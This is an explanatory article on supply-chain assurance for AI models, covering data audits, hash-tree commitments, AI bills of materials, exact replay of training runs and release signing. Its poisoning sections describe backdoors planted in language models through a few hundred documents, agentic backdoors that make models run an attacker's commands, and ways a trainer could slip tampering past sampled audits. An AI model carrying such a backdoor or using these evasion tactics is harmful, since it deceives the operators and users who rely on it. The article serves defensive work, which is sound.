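# Combining partial supply-chain controls into assurance for AI systems: data audit, reproducible training, evaluation and signed release

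## What has to be trusted in an AI system's supply chain?

The supply chain of an AI system is the series of steps that turns raw data into a model answering users' requests, and the people and software that carry out those steps. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, define it as all the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves the system's artifacts, from data collection to running in production. An artifact is a file or set of files that the chain produces, such as a dataset, a model or a software package. The most important artifact is the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour.

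Most organisations that use a model did not make it, so they have to rely on work they never saw. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. People build it from controls, which are measures that prevent or detect certain kinds of fault or attack. Four controls are available for AI models, each covering only part of the supply chain: auditing the training data, repeating the training, evaluating the finished model and signing the release.

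### One model, from raw data to a company's servers

A hypothetical company uses a language model to sort its customers' letters. A developer trained the original model and published its weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. Another firm fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller dataset of business letters. A volunteer then quantized the result, storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. He uploaded this version to a model hub, a public site for sharing models, and the company runs that copy on its own servers.

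The Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chain and lists accidental and malicious risks along it. The table applies that approach to the company's model.

| Stage | Who performs it | What can go wrong by accident | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer; the fine-tuning firm for its letters | Duplicate, mislabelled or illegal material gets in | Plant harmful examples or false labels |
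| Training | The developer, then the fine-tuning firm | A bug in a training library; the wrong version of a dataset | Alter the training code or take over the machines |
| Evaluation | Both firms, sometimes outside testers | The tests do not resemble the company's letters | Tamper with the test data or the results |
| Release | The fine-tuning firm and the hub | Someone uploads the wrong file | Steal the firm's password and replace the file |
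| Conversion | The volunteer | Accuracy drops at lower precision | Change the weights while quantizing them |
| Deployment | The company | Staff install a different version from the one they chose | Break into the software that runs the model |

Several of these things have happened. Cesarano and Monperrus report that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended that developers withdraw the affected models where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to the models descended from it, so nobody could list them all. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main hub for open-weight models, that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded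 them. These attacks were possible because some formats for saving a model can carry executable code alongside the numbers. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend a safer format, SafeTensors.

Other attacks work through the model's weights. In data poisoning, an attacker places harmful examples in the training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour. The model can learn a backdoor this way, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoored letter-sorter might handle every letter correctly except those containing a certain odd phrase, which it marks as urgent and approved. An attacker who controls the training machines can also install a backdoor without changing the dataset.

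Sources disagree about whether even the conversion step, quantization, is harmless. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that the precision lost is too small to make a model mispredict. Cesarano and Monperrus cite evidence that quantization can measurably reduce accuracy, particularly on numerical tasks and on inputs where the model is close to undecided. The later paper's view is safer to plan on. Both papers agree that the quantized file is a new artifact that needs its own record.

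### The claim that the company wants to rely on

The company would like to be able to say, roughly, that the model on its servers came from acceptable data through the training its makers declared, and that it passed the tests they reported. Any one of the four parts of this claim could be false while the other three are true.

1. The data were acceptable.
2. The declared training, run on those data, produced the weights.
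3. Those weights passed the stated tests.
4. The copy now running descends from those weights through known steps.

"Acceptable" needs a standard before anyone can check it, such as "lawful and free of deliberate poisoning". The statements about data and training also apply twice, because one firm trained the original model and another fine-tuned it. The fine-tuning firm may keep excellent records of its letters but know almost nothing about the data used to train the original model.

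The parts also have to refer to the same files. Suppose the fine-tuning firm tests the version it saved on Monday and releases the version it saved on Tuesday. The test report is accurate and the release is genuine, but nobody has tested the released weights.

Engineers guard against such mix-ups with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. If the test report and the release notice give the same hash, they concern the same file. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to produce a value that others can check with a matching public key. A valid signature means that someone holding the secret key signed exactly that content. An artifact's provenance is a record of where it came from and how it was made. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact or the process that made it, such as "we trained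 the weights with this hash on the dataset with that hash". The signature lets others detect changes to the statement, but the statement can still be wrong.

### Four partial controls

- A data audit is an examination of the training data, and of the records of their origin, against a stated standard. It bears on whether the data were acceptable, and the auditor can miss poisoned examples that look like ordinary ones.
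- Reproduction means that a second party repeats the declared training, or part of it, and compares the outcome with the released weights. It bears on whether that training produced them, and it gives no protection against bad data, because a poisoned dataset will poison the second run as well.
- Evaluation means that testers give the model chosen inputs and score its outputs. It measures behaviour on those inputs, so a backdoor goes unnoticed unless a tester happens on its trigger.
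- Release signing means that the publisher signs the hash of the released files and the user checks the signature before loading them. It ties the user's file to the publisher's, whatever the quality of the publisher's file.

A control's miss probability is the chance that it fails to stop or detect a given attack or fault. Suppose an auditor would catch 70 of every 100 datasets poisoned in some crude way. The audit's miss probability for that attack is then 0.3. It might be 0.95 for a subtler poisoning, so a single figure for a control means little unless the attack is named.

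A control can also raise a false alarm by flagging an artifact that has nothing wrong with it. False alarms take up investigators' time, and if there are enough of them, people stop investigating. They explain much of the difference between checking ordinary software and checking a trained model.

### How outsiders check ordinary software

A build platform is the automated system that turns source code into the program users install. An attacker who controls it can corrupt the program while leaving the source code clean, so reading the source would not expose the attack. This happened at the software company SolarWinds, where the intruders' implant added malicious behaviour during each build. The case is listed in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering.

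Reproducible builds are a defence against this attack. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) calls a build reproducible when anyone who starts from the same source code, build environment and instructions gets bit-for-bit identical files. An outsider fetches the source, recreates the recorded environment, runs the build and compares hashes with the published program. If the hashes match, the build platform added nothing that the outsider's own machine did not add. With several independent rebuilders, third parties can reach a consensus on whether someone compromised a build (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

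Debian, a large free operating system, is the best-known test of reproducible builds at scale. Levsen reported in May 2026 that rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages Debian was distributing for ordinary 64-bit PCs in "forky", its release in preparation, and 98.3% of the packages that run on any processor. For the stable release, "trixie", the figures were 95.6% and 91.7%. Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's PC packages as reproducible in a separate stress test, which deliberately varies the build conditions to expose fragile packages. The rebuild figures are more relevant to users because they cover the files users install.

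The remaining failures mostly have mundane causes. Levsen lists timestamps first, then the names of the build folders. Despite these failures, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the testing release if they fail the reproducibility check, along with existing packages that used to pass but now fail. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

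Results elsewhere are much worse, including for Python, the language of most AI software. In a preprint summarised by Reproducible Builds, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. Two automated rebuilding tools produced byte-for-byte matches in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers then wrote a comparison tool that uses fixed rules to ignore differences it can prove harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. However, users must now trust those rules, since an attacker would look for a change that the rules accept.

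The higher the match rate, the more likely a mismatch is to indicate tampering. Suppose attackers have tampered with one package in 1,000 and that tampering always breaks the match. At Debian's 97.2% match rate, about 28 of the 999 clean packages also fail, so one mismatch in 29 is an attack, and a small team could investigate all 29. At the better of the two Python rates, about 808 clean packages fail, so one mismatch in 809 is an attack.

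Reproducible builds and SLSA show that a program corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to judge the source. Levsen points out that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly, and SLSA does not address an organisation that sets out to produce malicious software.

### Why trained weights are harder

Cesarano and Monperrus divide an AI system's artifacts into symbolic and trained ones. A symbolic artifact, such as a training script or a prompt template, specifies behaviour through explicit logic that a person or machine wrote. Reviewers can read it, compare versions line by line or regenerate it from source. A trained artifact encodes behaviour in learned numbers. Trained artifacts include the original weights and everything derived from them, such as the company's fine-tuned and quantized versions. Nobody can work out what such a file will do by reading it, and testing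 provides limited assurance because testers see the outputs for only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

The methods of ordinary software security can in principle be applied to the symbolic side, but in practice there is an enormous amount of it. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects covering every role from data collection to serving, and included only projects whose use in production they could document independently. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, meaning other packages they need in order to work. Tracing the dependencies of those packages in turn gave 11,508 packages. The stack totals about 392 million lines of code, with 82.6 million in the chosen projects and 309 million, nearly four times as many, in their dependencies.

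These figures describe a representative stack, not any particular company's. A firm that only runs a finished model would install fewer of the projects, but the model's makers relied on the rest. The count omits indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, which the researchers did not trace, and programs that load only at run time, such as drivers for graphics processors. Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to general infrastructure that data collection, training and serving all share. Early in 2026, attackers exploited this kind of shared infrastructure at LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. They used a compromised dependency in its automated release pipeline to publish a version that stole users' cloud credentials.

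Rebuilding fails earlier for trained artifacts. A rebuilder needs the full recipe, but Chaudhuri and colleagues observed in 2024 that training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records, and that some training libraries let engineers add new data or code during a run. Datasets also change through cleaning and copying without getting a new version number. Even with a complete recipe, small differences in the order and rounding of calculations build up over millions of steps. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, two runs of the same procedure on the same machines therefore give different weights. They call training "inherently non-reproducible", which fairly describes normal practice on large runs, though engineers can suppress some of the variation with trade-offs.

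In the earlier illustration, an exact comparison would now flag all 1,000 artifacts, including the 999 clean ones, so a mismatch would not change the odds of an attack. The company can still use the hash of the weights to check whether it has the file that the fine-tuning firm released, but not to learn how the firm made it.

Attestations do not fill this gap by themselves, because they move trust from the artifact to whoever signs for it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces backdoored weights there. The cluster still signs its usual statements, and the signatures are valid. An honest rerun elsewhere gives different weights, but it would do so even without an attack, so the mismatch does not reveal the backdoor.

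Cesarano and Monperrus's most practical suggestion is to verify training separately from the rest of the pipeline. Preparing the data, saving the model to a file and quantizing it can give identical outputs from identical inputs, so outsiders can repeat these steps and compare hashes, as they would for an ordinary program. In the running example, the company could download the fine-tuned weights at full precision and repeat the volunteer's quantization with the same tool and settings. If the hashes match, it no longer has to trust the volunteer. For the two training runs, it has to rely on weaker evidence: signed records of the procedure, a statistical comparison between reruns, or attestations produced by secure hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus judge the last two promising but not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs.

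## What can an audit of training data establish?

An audit of training data can examine where the data came from, whether the developer trained the model on exactly those data, and whether their content is harmless. Establishing one of these does little to establish the others. For example, a developer might have a perfect record of copying a website on 3 March, but the website might have contained poisoned pages that day.

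| Question | Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Source records; logs of labelling and filtering | Steps that nobody logged; whether the sources were honest |
| Did the developer train on exactly these data? | A dataset hash published before training | Whether the training run read the files with that hash |
| Is the content harmless? | Random samples; scans of the whole dataset | Harmful material that neither reader nor scanner recognises |

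### Records of sources and filtering

A source record lists what a developer collected, from where and when. The date is needed because sources change. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a data vendor may change how it cleans data, or a web crawler how it removes duplicates, without notice. The change enters the next version of the dataset undetected unless the collecting software recorded the state of the source. Even a new rule for retrying failed downloads can change the dataset's contents.

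After collecting data, developers remove duplicates, fill in missing fields, add labels and generate synthetic examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the record of these steps the data's lineage. It includes a filtering log, which lists each filter's version and settings and the records it removed. If the developer kept the raw data, an auditor can rerun the same filters and compare the results, which would reveal a skipped filter or records added afterwards.

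Even a complete log does not show that the surviving records are harmless. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters remove planted text, using copies of crawled web pages where outsiders can leave comments. The researchers replaced the real comments with planted text and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of the pages whose planted text survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The researchers judged that the planted text made no significant difference. The filters discard pages for faults such as wrong length, wrong language or poor writing, and well-written malicious text may have none of these.

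### Fixing the dataset before training

A developer can commit to a dataset by publishing a value computed from it, so that any later change to the data can be detected. This value could be a hash of the whole file, but checking it would require the whole file, which the developer may be unwilling or legally unable to share. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, removes the need to share the whole file. For a dataset of eight records, it works as follows.

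1. The developer hashes each record, which gives eight hashes.
2. The developer joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. Repeating this step gives two hashes and then a single one, the root.
4. Before training starts, the developer signs and publishes the root with the number of records, and an outside service timestamps it.

Changing, moving or removing any record would change the root. Suppose an auditor wants proof that record 3 is in the dataset. The developer hands over record 3 and the hashes of record 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The auditor hashes record 3, joins the result to the hash of record 4 and hashes the combination. The auditor then repeats this step with the hash for 1–2 and again with the hash for 5–8. If the final hash equals the published root, record 3 was in the committed dataset.

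Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. A million records need 20 hashes, and 5.85 billion need 33, or about a kilobyte. The other records stay private if the developer adds a random number to each one before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short record and test the guess. The tree also supports random inspection, because the auditor picks positions after the root is public, when the developer can no longer substitute cleaner records.

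Proving that a record is absent takes more work. The developer has to sort the tree by hash, and somebody has to check the sorting. Even then, the proof rules out only exact copies of the record, since moving one comma changes the hash.

A developer could also commit to one dataset and train on another, and only checks on the training run itself can rule this out. A commitment also covers only what the committed file contains. LAION-5B, the image dataset in which investigators found illegal material, is an example. *Questions, answered*, a page by LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, describes LAION's datasets as lists of web addresses with the text found beside each image. Users must download the images themselves. A hash of the list fixes the addresses, but the images at those addresses can change or vanish, so two developers with identical lists may train on different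 images. The revised version, Re-LAION-5B, stores a hash of each image file next to its address, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. A downloader can therefore check whether an address still leads to the same file.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a structured list of a program's components. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, among them the American agency CISA, published a version for AI together with the European Commission. The guidance of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts its minimum elements into seven clusters:

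- the list itself, with its author, version, date and signature
- the system as a whole, including how data flow through it
- the models, with a hash of the weights, the training techniques and any earlier model they derive from
- the datasets
- the software and hardware the system runs on
- security measures
- performance indicators, including security metrics.

Each dataset gets ten entries: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, licence, and the software and other datasets it depends on. The provenance entry covers where the data came from, who created it, how it was collected, processed and labelled, and, for synthetic data, how it was generated.

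These entries mainly cover where the data came from and which files it consists of. The list includes much less about whether the data is harmless. The sensitivity entry shows whether a dataset contains personal, copyrighted or secret material, and a developer can mention data curation among the security measures, but there is no entry for the results of a search for poisoned data. The guidance's example of a dataset hash is a hash over the dataset file. If a developer also entered the root of a hash tree, outsiders could check individual records.

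The elements are voluntary and supplement the general list for all software, which CISA and its partners updated in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. A signature on the list identifies its author, who may not have made the components. In the letter-sorting example, the fine-tuning firm could complete all ten entries for its own letters but perhaps only the name for the original developer's data. The law firm Foley cautions buyers that a vendor's own attestation may not be an independently verifiable record. If a vendor refuses to disclose details, Foley suggests that the contract require escrow or a security review by a third party.

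### How few poisoned documents are enough

Harmlessness is the hardest of the three to establish, because a tiny amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a harmful behaviour in a model. The main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, so larger models received more. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of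 poisoned documents three times. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The backdoor took hold at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

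Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so treating 250 as a general threshold would be a mistake. Souly and colleagues also tested switching from English to German and, in fine-tuning, complying with harmful requests, but they describe the set of behaviours they tested as narrow. They did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In their language-switching experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

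*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a planted behaviour survives later training on clean data. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset to make models run an attacker's command when a prompt contained a trigger. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on this dataset, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. After the clean training, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% with another. It almost never did so without a trigger. The researchers also tried cutting the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for the simpler behaviour of producing gibberish. In a single training run with this amount, the weaker kind of trigger worked on only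 1.4% of prompts.

Evidence is mixed on how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger with each increase in model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its competitor and found that fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the effect in larger models. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while those with 709 million kept under 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so neither result refutes the other. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity depends on both model size and how far training has progressed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison, depending on the kind of clean data. An auditor therefore has no percentage below which poisoned data is safe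 to ignore.

### Why random inspection rarely finds them

The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Assuming for illustration that the clean documents were equally long, the largest model's 260 billion tokens would come to about 155 million documents. An auditor reading one at random would have a one in 619,000 chance of picking one of the 250 poisoned documents.

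Suppose an auditor reads a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the documents and recognises every poisoned one they read. The auditor misses each poisoned document with probability 1 − *f*, so they miss all 250 with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^250.

| Documents read | Hours, at one a minute | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 167 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,667 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,667 | 80% |
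| 1,840,000 | 30,700 | 95% |

The reading in the last row would take about 17 years of full-time work. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents has a 0.984 probability of missing this attack. These figures also generously assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned document they read. An auditor who recognised only half of them would have to read twice as many documents for the same chance of detecting the attack.

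Random sampling is better suited to finding common faults. If 10,000 randomly chosen documents contain nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents in the whole dataset are bad. That limit is useful for faults such as wrong labels or duplicates. In this dataset, however, 3 in 10,000 would be 46,000 documents, more than 180 times the number that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor.

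How much of a dataset an auditor can read depends on its size, and fine-tuning datasets are often small. If the fine-tuning firm used 20,000 letters, one person could read them all in about nine weeks.

### What targeted audits can still do

An auditor needs to read far fewer documents if there is reason to suspect a particular group, and source records can provide that reason. Suppose the records show that a million of the 155 million documents came from a site that anyone could edit, and suppose all 250 poisoned documents are in that group. Reading about 12,000 documents chosen at random from the group gives a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. If the poisoned documents are elsewhere, the auditor learns nothing about the other 154 million.

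Software can also scan every document, but it raises false alarms. An imaginary scanner that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000 would catch 225 of the 250, but it would also flag about 155,000 clean documents. The 25 that remain are fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker who expects the scan can plant 2,500 documents, and then 250 get through. This is why Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch nearly all the poison. They add that a filter has little to detect in poison written as ordinary prose.

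Scans work best when the auditor already has examples of what to look for, as in the audit of LAION-5B. LAION had released the dataset with a warning that it was uncurated and that harmful content might remain even after users filtered out the images LAION's classifier had tagged as unsafe. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared ordinary and perceptual hashes of its images with those of known illegal images. Perceptual hashes stay similar when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. He also looked for images that closely resembled known ones, and ran classifiers. The search found many hundreds of known illegal images, and many new candidates that outside parties then verified.

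Reports differ on the amount of illicit child imagery in LAION's dataset. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) gives more than 3,200 suspected images, over 1,000 of them later confirmed, while heise online gives 1,673 references. LAION took its datasets offline (Fortune, 2023) and worked with child-protection organisations that supplied lists of link and image hashes. It removed 2,236 links that matched these lists, according to 404 Media. That is one in 2.6 million of the 5.85 billion entries that LAION (2023) counted, so a random sample of 10,000 entries would have had a 0.4% chance of including even one.

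LAION (2024) describes the revised dataset as thoroughly cleaned of "known links to suspected CSAM". The dataset could still contain an image that no child-protection organisation had yet catalogued.

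## Can a training run be reproduced, and what does a match show?

The simplest way to check that a developer trained on the committed dataset is to repeat the run and compare the weights. But rounding differences normally prevent an exact match, and few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model. Engineers have ways around both problems, though each has drawbacks.

### Three numbers with two totals

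Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first.

- From the left, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
- From the right, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

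Real machines keep more digits, but the same problem appears in later digits. In the format most programming languages use by default, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6.

Training consists largely of such sums. In each step, the software runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, and computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, then adjusts them all slightly. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes three places where the order of additions can vary.

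- Chips add in different orders. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of small units and combines their subtotals in a pattern specific to that chip, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other.
- Batches depend on the size of the cluster. Standard data-loading software deals out examples according to the number of machines, so a rerun on fewer machines processes them in a different order.
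- Machines have to add up one another's gradients. Each computes a gradient for its share of the batch, and the communication software sums them in an order that depends on the number of machines and the connections between them. The same sum on a single device came within about one part in 100 billion of the cluster's result, but did not match it exactly.

The optimizer writes these differences into the weights, the next step starts from the altered weights, and the gap grows.

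Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, and Donaghy and colleagues require exact matches. Xia, Xu and Wang reject accepting results that are merely close because an attacker could keep each change within the tolerance and let the changes accumulate over many steps.

An exact match on the same machine is fairly easy to get, because most training software has a deterministic mode that gives the same result every time on the same hardware and software. Donaghy and colleagues use "reproducible" only for the stronger property of getting the same result, down to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. Open-1B shows that a whole training run can have this property.

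### A model whose training outsiders can replay

Open-1B is a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. The company Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 GPUs. Gensyn released the data, the code, a hash of the training state for every step, and a checkpoint (a full saved copy of the state) for every hundredth step.

To make the steps repeatable, Gensyn wrote a library of mathematical operations that adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Where chips handle a number differently, the library matches the least capable chip. For example, Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, so the library does the same on every chip. The order of the training examples depends only on a published random seed and the list of data files, not on the number of machines. The machines also combine their gradients in a fixed order.

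An auditor can then check a step on a single computer, which may be an ordinary PC or a Mac:

1. The auditor loads the training state from just before the step.
2. The software rebuilds the batch from the seed and the published data.
3. The computer does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another and adds up the gradients in the cluster's order.
4. It updates the weights, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

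Fixing the order of every sum makes training much slower. On the same six servers, a standard version of the model processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as Gensyn's version, even though Gensyn's used 8-bit arithmetic, which takes less compute. Hashing the state added about six seconds to each step, which raises the ratio to about 6.7. Gensyn hopes to remove most of the hashing time by moving the hashing onto the GPUs.

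The expense also limited how much Gensyn could train. Open-1B trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and averages 25.4 on a shared set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. The demonstration therefore shows that exact replay works across 48 GPUs, but it doesn't yet show that anyone can afford it for a competitive model.

A lone auditor could not check the whole run. One of Gensyn's eight-GPU servers processed about 42,000 tokens a second, so one of its GPUs might process 5,300. At that rate, a typical step of 4.7 million tokens would take 15 minutes and the entire run about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps. If they cover every step, they would detect even one altered step, provided that the auditor who checked it was honest.

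### What a random sample catches

An auditor working alone has to choose which steps to replay. Suppose a fraction *f* of the steps is bad, meaning that the recorded result does not follow from the declared data and procedure. A randomly chosen step is good with probability 1 − *f*. If the auditor draws *k* steps independently, all of them are good with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one bad step is therefore

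1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

The table applies this formula to an imaginary run of 100,000 steps, assuming that a replay always exposes a bad step.

| Bad steps in 100,000 | 100 replays | 1,000 replays | 10,000 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The chance of detection depends almost entirely on *k* times *f*, the number of bad steps the auditor can expect to draw. It is about 63% when that number is 1 and about 95% when it is 3. An auditor who never draws the same step twice does slightly better than the formula, but the difference matters only for large samples. Even this auditor would have to replay 95,000 of the 100,000 steps to have a 95% chance of catching a single bad one.

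It is easy to overestimate *f*. Suppose an attacker alters the weights at step 600 and trains honestly from then on. Every state in the remaining 99,400 steps differs from what it should have been, but each of those steps follows correctly from the one before and passes its check, so only step 600 is bad. Xia and colleagues make this point about their own audits.

An attacker can make tampering harder to detect by concentrating it in a few steps. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a gibberish backdoor. If an attacker added that many undeclared documents to a run like Open-1B's and scattered them at random, they would affect about 250 of the 80,957 steps, and replaying 1,000 random steps would expose at least one with a probability of about 95%. But a typical step holds around 3,500 documents, so all 250 could fit into ten steps. The chance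 of detection would then fall to about 12%, though the backdoor might not work with the documents concentrated this way.

If a checkpoint is saved only every 100 steps, an auditor who draws step 150 has to replay steps 101 to 149 first. It would therefore make sense to draw whole blocks of 100 steps and check every step in them. In the imaginary run, if 100 bad steps are scattered at random, ten blocks have about a 63% chance of including at least one, the same as 1,000 separate draws. If all 100 bad steps are in one block, the chance for ten blocks falls to 1%. More frequent checkpoints would allow smaller blocks, but saving them takes more storage and time.

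### Why the trainer has to commit first

The formula assumes that the bad steps are set before the auditor draws the sample and cannot change afterward. A trainer who knew the sample in advance could do those steps honestly and cheat on the others, and one who could edit the records after the draw could repair the sampled steps.

The trainer first commits to the entire run. Each step's record contains hashes of the state before the step, the batch, the state after the step and the previous record, so changing any record would change all the hashes that follow. The state has to include more than the weights. Xia and colleagues explain that the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the dataset all affect the next step, and that a trainer could tamper with any of these that the record left out.

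Only then does the auditor draw the steps, using random numbers that the trainer could not have predicted. Xia and colleagues' design takes them from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random value at regular intervals. The first value after the auditor has acknowledged the trainer's final hash determines the sample. (The prototype that they tested used random numbers generated locally after the commitment.)

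The trainer must also be limited to one attempt. If a bad run has a 5% chance of passing, a trainer who can discard an unlucky commitment and submit a slightly different one will pass after about 20 tries on average. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address this by registering each attempt under a single-use number and counting an abandoned run as a failure.

### Auditing a fine-tuning job

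Xia and colleagues' system, ReplayAudit, is for a client who pays another firm to fine-tune a model. The firm might skip steps to save money, or use the wrong settings. The jobs use LoRA, which uses less computing power than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps and planted three faults. After the run was sealed, the auditing software sampled ten steps. It accepted seven and stopped at step 35, where the recorded size of the weight change was zero but the replay produced 0.085. Training took 363 seconds and the audit took about 145, so on this short run the audit added about 40% to the training time.

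The researchers replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly. If the steps were independent trials, the false-alarm rate would be below about 1 in 700 steps. All 29 audits of an honest run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model passed. All nine audits of three tampered runs ended in rejection, though nine is too few to estimate a detection rate.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the audit features made training take 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the texts. Nearly all of the extra time came from the deterministic arithmetic, and keeping the records added less than 1%. Open-1B had a much higher overhead because it aimed for identical results on different kinds of hardware, whereas ReplayAudit requires the auditor to have the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. The auditor must also see the checkpoints and the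 training data, which some clients and firms will not want to show to a third party.

ReplayAudit also tries to improve on random sampling. Its software ranks the steps by how unusual their reported errors and weight changes look, then takes about 80% of the sample from the most unusual 15%. In 200-step runs, that 15% contained 9 of 15 steps with a wrongly raised learning rate (the size of each adjustment), but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In timing tests on the smaller model, the ranking cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% for the two learning-rate cases, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. The researchers set the sample sizes for these timing tests with knowledge of the planted faults.

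The ranking depends on reports that the trainer supplies. When the researchers smoothed the reports at the bad steps, none of those steps ranked in the top 15%, and the audit needed 92 samples, compared with 74 for plain random sampling. Plain random sampling is therefore safer against a trainer who is trying to hide bad steps.

### Checking while the run is in progress

Liu and Sharma run the replays during training. Their software runs alongside the trainer's program and, before each update, records fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state and a hash of the batch. After the update, it fingerprints the result. A hash of these records selects about 1% of updates for checking. For each of these, the software restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results. It signs each log entry and chains it to the previous one. An outsider can later verify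 the chain on an ordinary processor without retraining.

Hashing billions of weights at every training step is slow, as Gensyn found, so the software makes a fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a much smaller fixed random matrix and hashing the product. Changing even a few weights almost always changes the product. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, the whole system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

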